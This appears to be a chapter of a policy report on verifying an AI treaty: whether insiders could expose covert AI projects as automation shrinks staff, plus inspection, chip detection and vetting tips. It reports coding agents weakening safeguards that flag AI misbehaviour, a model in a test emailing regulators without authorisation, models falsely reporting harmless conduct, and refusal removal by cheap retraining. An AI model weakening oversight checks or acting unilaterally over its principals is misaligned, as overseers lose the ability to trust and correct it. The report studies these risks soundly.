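Interviewing researchers can help expose a prohibited project only if the project needs researchers who understand it. AI systems already write most of the code at the leading companies and finish many research tasks unaided, though people still decide what to work on. If AI takes over those decisions too, a covert project might have very few people worth interviewing.

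### What AI does and what people still do

The table combines figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It also includes later figures from both companies that appear in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, for example by writing and running code.

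| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| New code at Anthropic written by its model, Claude | Low single digits, early 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| OpenAI tasks of 2–4 human hours that agents finished without help | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 |
| OpenAI tasks of 4–8 human hours that agents finished without help | 13%, March 2026 | 35%, October 2026 |
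| Eight-hour agent workdays per OpenAI researcher per day | Below 1 until June 2026 | 5.7, October 2026 |

These numbers measure different things. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. OpenAI's researchers changed what they gave to agents during the year, so better delegation may explain part of the improvement.

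The typical Anthropic engineer also added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that if coding had once taken half of engineers' time and the rest of the job were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could at most double code output. So either engineers now work in ways that need more code, or much of the extra code is worth little.

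The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Globaia adds that METR thought the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training.

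People still choose the research problems. OpenAI reports that its staff set research priorities and judge results, and that high-level planning makes up very little of its agents' output. Anthropic gave agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

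The human lead in judgement may not last. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen a wrong direction and asked its models what they would have done next. Its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. Because the test included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, it overstates the models' judgement relative to researchers', but it does show the models improving.

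### More staff, but less contact between them

Automation has not yet reduced staff numbers at the leading companies. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, while Claude took over most of the coding. OpenAI has also been hiring, and it credits new hires with part of this year's increase in safety work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In the same OpenAI report, the median researcher said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. The question was hypothetical, so the answer isn't evidence of planned job cuts.

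A company in a race uses automation to do more with a growing staff, but a covert project could use it to reach a fixed goal with fewer people. Anthropic thinks a company of 100 can increasingly do the work of 1,000, and that the ratio could become far larger even if people still set the direction.

Even where headcounts are rising, each employee may know less about what colleagues are doing. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell this year as people took their problems to AI agents instead, and one team stopped holding the sessions. An Anthropic employee said that asking colleagues for small favours used to create "a little mutual awareness", and that asking Claude does not. People outside a project can learn that it exists through conversations like these.

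### Experts and chips, or only chips

Scher argues that most AI research now needs both human experts and computing power, but will need only computing power once AI systems are good enough at research. AI systems are also easy to copy and harder to find than people. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying limits on research.

A covert project would also need a copy of a capable model. It could download one if a developer had released it openly. Otherwise it would have to steal one or get one from a cooperative company, and Scher doubts that corporate security would stop a well-resourced state. Renting access to a commercial model would be riskier, because the provider could read the project's requests.

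It is less clear how many chips the project would need. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and worked out from the original papers how much hardware each had taken. About half could have been developed with eight or fewer H100 chips. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

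Barnett's figures count the experiments in published papers, but not the failures before them or the later work needed to show that an idea held up at scale. They also cover only pre-training, the first and longest stage of making a language model, and only innovations that the developers disclosed. However, researchers with few chips would probably have done the same work with less computing power.

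The hardware used to develop a typical innovation has also grown, roughly doubling each year, and Barnett projects that the median innovation will use about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations by 2028. The hypothetical hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents described earlier could perform that many operations in about 28 hours. If 49 attempts failed for each one that worked, the site would still need only about two months per innovation, although the same chips would also have to run the AI researchers.

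### Does computing power hold automated research back?

If automated research needs enormous numbers of chips, a covert project will need a large building and many people to run it; otherwise, the project could be small in every respect. Researchers disagree about which is more likely, and Scher notes that nobody has settled the matter publicly.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four leading laboratories from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite answers from two economic models. In the first, research labour could readily replace computing power, so a huge supply of AI researchers would keep accelerating progress. In the second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra researchers achieved little without extra chips. Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI, argued in 2025 that automated researchers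 could run smaller experiments and choose them better, so a shortage of chips was unlikely to stop a rapid acceleration in its early stages, though it might later.

Evidence from inside the companies is also mixed. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on one group of models for security reasons, and its researchers switched most of the freed chips to other models within a week. They found a use for the chips so quickly that they probably had more ideas than computing power to test them. But according to Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, so a laboratory can speed up a good deal without such growth.

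### From 1,000 informed insiders to 50

Suppose a large covert programme would need 1,000 informed insiders today and automation cuts this to 50. If each person's disclosure rate stays the same, the expected number of disclosures falls by a factor of 20. The table applies the formula 1 − exp(−rNt) over two years, using three of the rates estimated earlier.

| Insiders as talkative as | Disclosures per million per year | Chance of exposure with 1,000 | Chance with 50 |
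|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff who knew of the 2023 hack | 1,400 | 94% | 13% |
| NSA staff, if 300 knew of PRISM | 400 | 55% | 4% |
| Workers in Dimona's plutonium plant | 235 | 37% | 2% |

At the highest rate, automation cuts the chance of exposure from near certain to roughly one in eight. If the project also finished in half the time, the chance would fall to 7 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of exposure within two years, each of the 50 people would need a 2.3 per cent chance of talking each year, about 16 times the OpenAI rate.

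Each person would probably be less likely to report the project, too, because 50 people are even easier to vet than 200. A few might be more alarmed than any researcher today because they would be watching AI improve itself in a secret project, but the organisers would try to keep such people out.

### Who would still know

Automating research would remove only some of the people who know about a covert project. Of the 200 informed insiders in the project sketched earlier, 100 worked on the model, 20 were managers, lawyers and security staff, and 80 built, supplied or ran the site. If AI replaced 90 of the model team, 110 people would still know. At the OpenAI rate, the chance of exposure within two years would fall from 43 per cent to 27 per cent. To reduce the number of insiders to 50, the organisers would also have to hide the building's purpose from 60 of the 80 site workers.

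Only ten of those 110 would be researchers. This seriously weakens the argument about concentrated talent, which depends on AI researchers being mobile, well connected abroad and publicly visible. Electricians and security guards are usually none of these. A treaty body that monitored conferences and publication lists would be tracking people the project no longer needed.

The executives and officials who ordered the violation would have the least reason to report it. Security staff would know that something was secret, but their employer would have chosen them for their discretion. Data centre technicians are more promising as whistleblowers, since they see the chips and may work for a contractor with no stake in the project.

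Power companies would notice a large site. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so 10,000 of them would draw about 14 megawatts, as much as more than 10,000 American homes. A factory can use that much too, so high electricity use would be a reason to investigate but would not prove anything. Eight H100s would use only about as much as nine homes. Chip dealers would know who bought the hardware, unless the project had bought through a front company or taken chips from a lawful data centre.

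At a declared developer, automation could remove nearly everyone who might object to a violation. The earlier estimate was 70 informed insiders, 50 of whom worked on the model. If only five of those 50 remained, the total would be 25, and most of them would be managers who had approved the violation. Monitoring training runs is one of the most important jobs here, because an engineer who watches a run is more likely to notice that it has gone on four days too long. OpenAI's agents have already succeeded without help in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring runs for problems, compared with 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for running finished models.

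### Monitoring AI systems instead of people

Losing human witnesses would matter less if inspectors could monitor the AI systems that replaced them. Scher points out that intensive monitoring of AI raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. A company can keep everything its agents write and every command they run, whereas recording every word a researcher says would be unreasonable. Inspectors could have other AI systems search these records for prohibited research and pass only suspicious cases to a human.

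Such records would also give whistleblowers evidence. A technician who copied a week of agents' logs might have better proof than a physicist who remembered a conversation at Los Alamos.

But inspectors would have to know that the records were complete. OpenAI said that two of its internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, EconoTimes reports. A developer that wanted to cheat could do the same on purpose, or disguise prohibited work as something else. Companies will also resist sharing what the logs contain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Inspectors would need the right to report a violation to the treaty's members even if the company considered the details confidential.

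Monitoring AI systems could replace human witnesses only at declared developers, because a covert project's logs would be on chips that inspectors don't know about.

### Whether a treaty could come first

A treaty that took effect before full automation might keep human researchers necessary. Scher suggests forbidding developers to train models that could automate research, for example by limiting code to 5 per cent of the training data and capping scores on tests of research ability.

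There may not be much time to set up verification before AI systems do most of the research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 15 months from now. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to go from signature to entry into force. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere took about two months, but it had no inspections and covered explosions that other states could detect from a distance.

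Even an immediate halt would leave today's models in existence. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A covert project with a copy of one of them would start with most of its coding automated. It would still need some people with good judgement about what to try, at least until its own research removed that need.

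### AI systems that refuse or report

An AI system that does prohibited research has access to the evidence, so it could in principle be an informant itself. Some models have acted as informants in tests. In its May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described giving the model an email account, a simulated job at a drug company and instructions to act boldly. When the model found evidence of falsified clinical trials, it wrote to regulators without asking anyone.

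*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested models from several developers on staged misconduct. Reporting rates varied widely between models. Models reported more often when their instructions urged them to act morally, and less often when their task was more complex or they had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. Agents in a real laboratory would usually have complex tasks and detailed workflows, so they would probably report misconduct less often than the most striking demonstrations suggest.

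Models also report harmless conduct. In Anthropic's tests with Petri, a tool it released in October 2025, some models tried to expose companies for putting sugar in sweets or clean water in the ocean. If each of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents made one false report every 10,000 days, a treaty body would receive about three a day from that company alone.

Developers currently discourage their models from reporting to outsiders. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could do serious harm and society has made no arrangements for such reports. Claude may still refuse to take part in something it considers wrong. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists whistleblowing among the goals its models must not adopt on their own. Neither policy rules out authorised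 reporting, so a treaty could require declared developers to give their models a channel to the inspectors.

The operator of a covert project could shut off this source fairly easily. It could keep its agents on a network with no outside connection, tell them that the treaty body had approved the work, or give each one a task too narrow to reveal the purpose. It could also retrain the model. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most refusals from an open Meta model with one chip and less than $200. Scher judges that training models to refuse restricted research is not yet robust.

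Thousands of agents are also not independent witnesses if they run on the same model, because a change that silences one will probably silence them all. A project with 1,000 human researchers has to worry that one of them will object even if the rest don't, but an operator using AI agents can test the model privately, as often as it likes, and start work only when the model has stopped objecting.

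## How much could a treaty rely on insiders?

An operator can test its AI agents until none of them objects, so revealing a covert project from the inside would still mostly depend on people. None of the leading proposals relies on insiders alone. The proposals from Scher and from Baker and colleagues both combine information from insiders with monitoring of AI chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists whistleblower protection as one of four routes to verification.

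### What the proposals ask of insiders

To expose a violation, an insider has to know about the activity, recognise that it breaks the treaty, object to it, report it safely and be believed. Each proposed measure makes one or two of these steps easier.

A secure reporting channel makes it safer for insiders to report violations. Baker and colleagues propose that staff regularly visit an inspectors' building, which would help where encryption can't, for example when an employer has tampered with someone's computer or pointed a camera at their desk. An AI developer could send all its relevant staff. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud division have around 100,000 employees each, so they would send only those most likely to know something, and the rest could use anonymous internet services. An employer might deliberately send the wrong people. To detect this, inspectors could compare the list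 of visitors with publications and social media, and check that visitors understand the jobs they claim to do. An impostor could also report the deception.

The same building could help employees learn about a violation. Baker and colleagues describe a computer there that holds some of the employer's declarations, such as its training code and the share of chips each project uses. The employee reads them while a representative of each side supervises without being able to see the screen. Inspectors take away only a hash, a short fingerprint of the files that lets them check whether the files match what the company declared elsewhere.

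Asylum makes reporting safer for whistleblowers and their families, provided they can leave the country. But if asylum depends on inspectors confirming the report, an honest insider who might be mistaken has a reason to keep quiet. Without that condition, the offer will attract false reports from people like Janabi, who applied for asylum in Germany and then made up a story that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories.

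Financial rewards could persuade people to inform even if they don't object to the project. Scher and colleagues take as their model the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which has paid informants over $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could base its rewards on the value of the hardware an informant exposes. They put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so a hidden site with 10,000 would contain about $310 million worth of chips. At the SEC's rate of 10 to 30 per cent, the informant would receive between $31 million and $94 million. That might not tempt a leading researcher, since a few have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions, but it would be a fortune to an electrician. The project would still need electricians after AI had replaced most of its researchers.

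Large rewards also encourage false reports. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone else can confirm the allegation, which would at least stop people from profiting by inventing one.

Interviews can reveal a violation even if nobody interviewed objects to it, because separate accounts may not match. Both sides want safeguards, but some of these would make interviews less useful. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but a frightened researcher would be unlikely to speak freely in front of an official. Baker and colleagues would limit inspectors to agreed questions and let the employer ask its staff whether the inspectors had kept to them, but the employer could also use that conversation to find out who had said too much. Baker and colleagues also suggest having citizens of neutral countries conduct the interviews,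 which seems less likely to backfire.

Scher also proposes that high-risk organisations regularly submit statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that no banned research is under way or planned. The precedent is the American rule that chief executives and finance chiefs must certify their company's accounts every quarter, with criminal penalties for lying. People who have to sign may ask questions they would otherwise have avoided, which helps them learn about and recognise violations. If they already know of a violation, they would have to lie to conceal it, instead of just keeping quiet.

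Scher thinks signed statements would require few resources but would be useless against a highly competent violator, who could pick five people who knew nothing. Inspectors could make this harder by choosing the signatories at random. In the earlier example of a declared developer, 50 of the 500 people working on the model recognised the violation. A random sample of five from that team would include at least one of the 50 about 41 per cent of the time, and a sample of 20 would do so about 88 per cent of the time, though someone who recognised the violation could still sign.

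Leaders could also order their staff to report violations. Scher's example is James Schlesinger, who as CIA director in 1973 told all employees to report anything outside the agency's legal charter. Their reports filled about 700 pages, and the *New York Times* exposed some of the abuses the following year. Such an order helps people recognise a violation and gives them permission to object. It would do little good if the leader who gave it was also hiding the project.

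Nobody has measured how much these measures would add. Suppose together they doubled the chance of getting through two of the five steps, making each insider four times as likely to expose the project. If the 200 informed insiders in the imagined covert project started out as talkative as the OpenAI staff who knew of the 2023 hack, the chance of exposure within two years would rise from 43 to 89 per cent. If they started out like the workers in Dimona's plutonium plant, it would rise from 9 to only 31 per cent. So the measures could make insiders a strong safeguard in a country where people already talk, but a much weaker one elsewhere.

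### Inspecting a whole laboratory

Scher suggests having inspectors work full-time inside declared developers, and cites America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Such inspectors would not have to wait for reports. Scher also lists automated review of all the developer's code, monitoring software on work computers, advance registration of research plans, and records of meetings and chip use. Together, these measures would extend inspection from the chips to the whole laboratory.

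A resident inspector would learn who works on what and might notice when a team stopped talking about its project. Staff could also confide in someone they knew, although their managers might see them do it.

Resident inspectors can miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The damage had built up over years while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the plant. An AI developer that was deliberately hiding a banned experiment would be harder to catch than a plant operator that had neglected maintenance.

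Companies would also worry that inspectors from a rival country would steal their methods. Baker and colleagues mention an idea from Harack and colleagues to physically isolate volunteer auditors so that they can't pass on what they see. But isolated auditors would lose the informal contact with staff that makes a resident inspector useful. A treaty might need some auditors who can see the code and others who can talk to staff.

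### Uranium, chips and the value of a witness

Nuclear work can leave evidence that lasts long after the work stops. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in September 2007, and Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building. When the IAEA took samples there the following June, it still found particles of processed uranium. AI chips would leave nothing comparable in a hall that had once held them, and wiped chips wouldn't show what they had computed.

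Before anyone moves the chips, their cooling equipment is the best physical clue. *How to Catch a GPU* describes how this clue is weaker at smaller sites.

| H100-equivalents | Heat to remove | Cooling equipment | What else looks like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very few buildings of the same size |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
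| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any business; the site fits in a 12-metre container |

The largest site in the table needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. *How to Catch a GPU* also cites a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The paper's conclusion that sites are mostly detectable down to 10,000 H100-equivalents depends heavily on this single test, and intelligence agencies may do better.

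Electricity records would also reveal large sites more easily than small ones. The paper cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. But millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much electricity as a site with 100 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would also have to get the records from the local power company, which the government under suspicion may control.

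These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. A determined government might conceal even the largest one in the table, but hiding a site takes extra people. Baker and colleagues give the example of building a data centre under water to hide it from satellites. Only a few companies have done this, so the government might need to hire one of them, and the company's engineers would wonder why the customer wanted the site under water. A government that buried the site or disguised it as a factory would have more companies to choose from, but it would still have to explain the cooling system to the people who installed it.

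Nuclear plants can be hidden too. Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, and Western governments revealed it in 2009, before it had enriched any uranium. But even a hidden enrichment plant needs uranium, which inspectors can try to account for from the mine onwards. Inspectors could similarly track new AI chips from the factory, but millions of chips are already in use.

Because physical evidence is weaker in AI, insiders could matter more there without being any more reliable. Suppose that insiders have a 20 per cent chance of exposing either kind of project, while physical evidence has a 90 per cent chance of revealing a nuclear project and a 30 per cent chance of revealing an AI project. If the two work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

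1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 92 per cent for the nuclear project, and

1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44 per cent for the AI project.

Insiders add two percentage points in the first case and 14 in the second, which makes them seven times as valuable for AI, but the AI project is still more likely than not to escape detection. In practice the two kinds of evidence would not be fully independent, because a government that hides its buildings well probably also chooses its staff well.

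### The optimistic case

The most detailed optimistic case is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can audit. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, summarises its supplement on covert projects in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The supplement estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

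If that is right, the treaty doesn't need very reliable insiders, because it could survive missing a covert project for several years. An insider who came forward in the fifth year would still be in time, but would be too late under a treaty where a hidden site could do serious harm within months.

The 1.5 per cent is just above the forecasters' range. They estimated that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent with a competent effort that began a year before the deal. Their median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. One branch of the scenario has a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has about 200 million. That is only 0.25 per cent of the total, but it is 50 times the size of the hidden site imagined earlier.

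The forecasters think the United States would very likely detect a project of that size, although they are less sure of this than of what will be possible by 2040. By then, they expect reliable lie detectors and AI systems that can audit a site without revealing its secrets. Scher suggests funding research into lie detection, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because governments could abuse the technology. A reliable lie detector would help inspectors interview the staff of a secret laboratory, but it would also help the secret police identify staff who had talked to inspectors.

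Harack and colleagues are more modestly optimistic. Working from deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, they find that countries could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. This mainly applies to data centres that inspectors can enter, and applies less to hidden ones.

Past smuggling is a good reason to doubt that investigators could find 98.5 per cent of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's computing capacity and more than the 500,000 in Plan A's covert project. Many of these chips are probably in ordinary Chinese data centres, and China would have to declare them under a treaty. But a government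 that wanted to hide some chips would naturally start with those that American sales records don't trace to China.

Critics also question whether a covert project would stay slow. Plan A predicts that it would, because the project would have few chips. But a few chips might be enough if somebody discovered a much more efficient way to train AI. Because Plan A would make AI research public, the covert project would learn of the discovery along with everyone else. The forecasters propose that the two governments hold back new methods and let progress come mainly from additional chips, which don't leak. One critic would go further and restrict what researchers can tell each other. That might slow a covert project, but it would also weaken the professional contacts through which outsiders could notice one.

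Another criticism is that leaders may explain away the evidence. This seems at least as serious, since Britain and the United States kept quiet about what Pasechnik revealed of Soviet biological weapons. The forecasters themselves give something like Plan A only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

### From a tip to a finding

Suppose an electrician anonymously tells the treaty body about a converted warehouse that contains about 10,000 AI chips, and sends the address and a photograph. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bans unmonitored sites of this size, whatever the chips are used for, so inspectors would only have to establish that the chips are there.

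A photograph proves little by itself, because anyone can now make a convincing fake with AI. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will flood intelligence agencies with disinformation and noise, and that this will make human sources more important. A treaty body would also receive more false reports, and they would be more convincing.

It would therefore need evidence that the informant didn't supply. The table shows how such evidence might build up if one report in 50 is true to begin with. All the percentages are assumptions.

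| Evidence | Share of true reports that have it | Share of false reports that have it | Chance the report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address and photograph only | All | All | 2% |
| Satellite images show a large cooling system | 90% | 30% | 6% |
| Trade records show unexplained purchases of servers or transformers | 50% | 5% | 38% |
| The informant supplies the serial number of an unregistered chip, and its maker confirms it | 30% | 1% | 95% |

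The cooling system adds less evidence than it would if false reports were about random buildings. Mistaken people usually report a place that looks suspicious, and anyone inventing a story would too.

Trade records can be detailed enough to trace restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to find universities and research institutes that had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips as part of larger contracts. It also traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. A secret project wouldn't publish its purchases, but its suppliers might still have to file customs forms.

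A serial number is the most useful evidence because it would be hard for an outsider to guess. To get it, the treaty body would need a way to send questions back to the informant without learning the informant's identity. The body should ask only for details that many workers could know, since a number visible in just one locked room could identify the person who copied it.

The calculation also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, which would be wrong if a government had planted the report. A rival that wanted inspectors to search a military base could send in a false report and buy a few servers through a front company to support it. The violator might send in false reports too, because the treaty's members would be less willing to let inspectors search an eleventh warehouse after they had found nothing in ten.

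Inspectors shouldn't wait until they are 95 per cent sure. If they search when they are 38 per cent sure, about six searches in ten would find nothing, which may be acceptable if member states see inspections as routine. To protect the electrician, inspectors could base their request on the satellite images and trade records, and visit several similar buildings in the same week.

Baker and colleagues suggest that when evidence is unclear, the government should first be asked to explain it, perhaps through a permanent commission, with closer investigation to follow if necessary. That order makes sense for a declared developer whose figures are inconsistent. For a hidden site, asking first would give the operators time to clear the building, so the inspection should come first.

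Scher describes two ways to get access to a site. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could issue a search warrant. Or the treaty could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a member can demand a search of any site in another member state at short notice. The convention's executive council can block an abusive request within 12 hours, but only by a three-quarters majority. No country has ever demanded such a search, so nobody knows how well it would work against a government determined to resist.

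The convention's deadlines would also be too long for AI. A government can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. In that time, 10,000 H100s could do nearly four times as much computation as the draft treaty allows for a single training run. Or the operators could remove the chips, whose servers, about 1,250 of them, would weigh some 160 tonnes and fill perhaps ten lorries. An AI treaty would need much faster access, and inspectors would have to watch the gates from the start.

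If inspectors find the chips, they have proved the violation and can pay the electrician, who could claim the reward with a code. If the government refuses to let them in, the treaty can treat that as a violation too. The hardest result to interpret would be an empty hall with ten megawatts of cooling and no good explanation. Inspectors could then interview the power company's staff, check satellite images for lorries leaving the site, and ask the electrician where the servers went.
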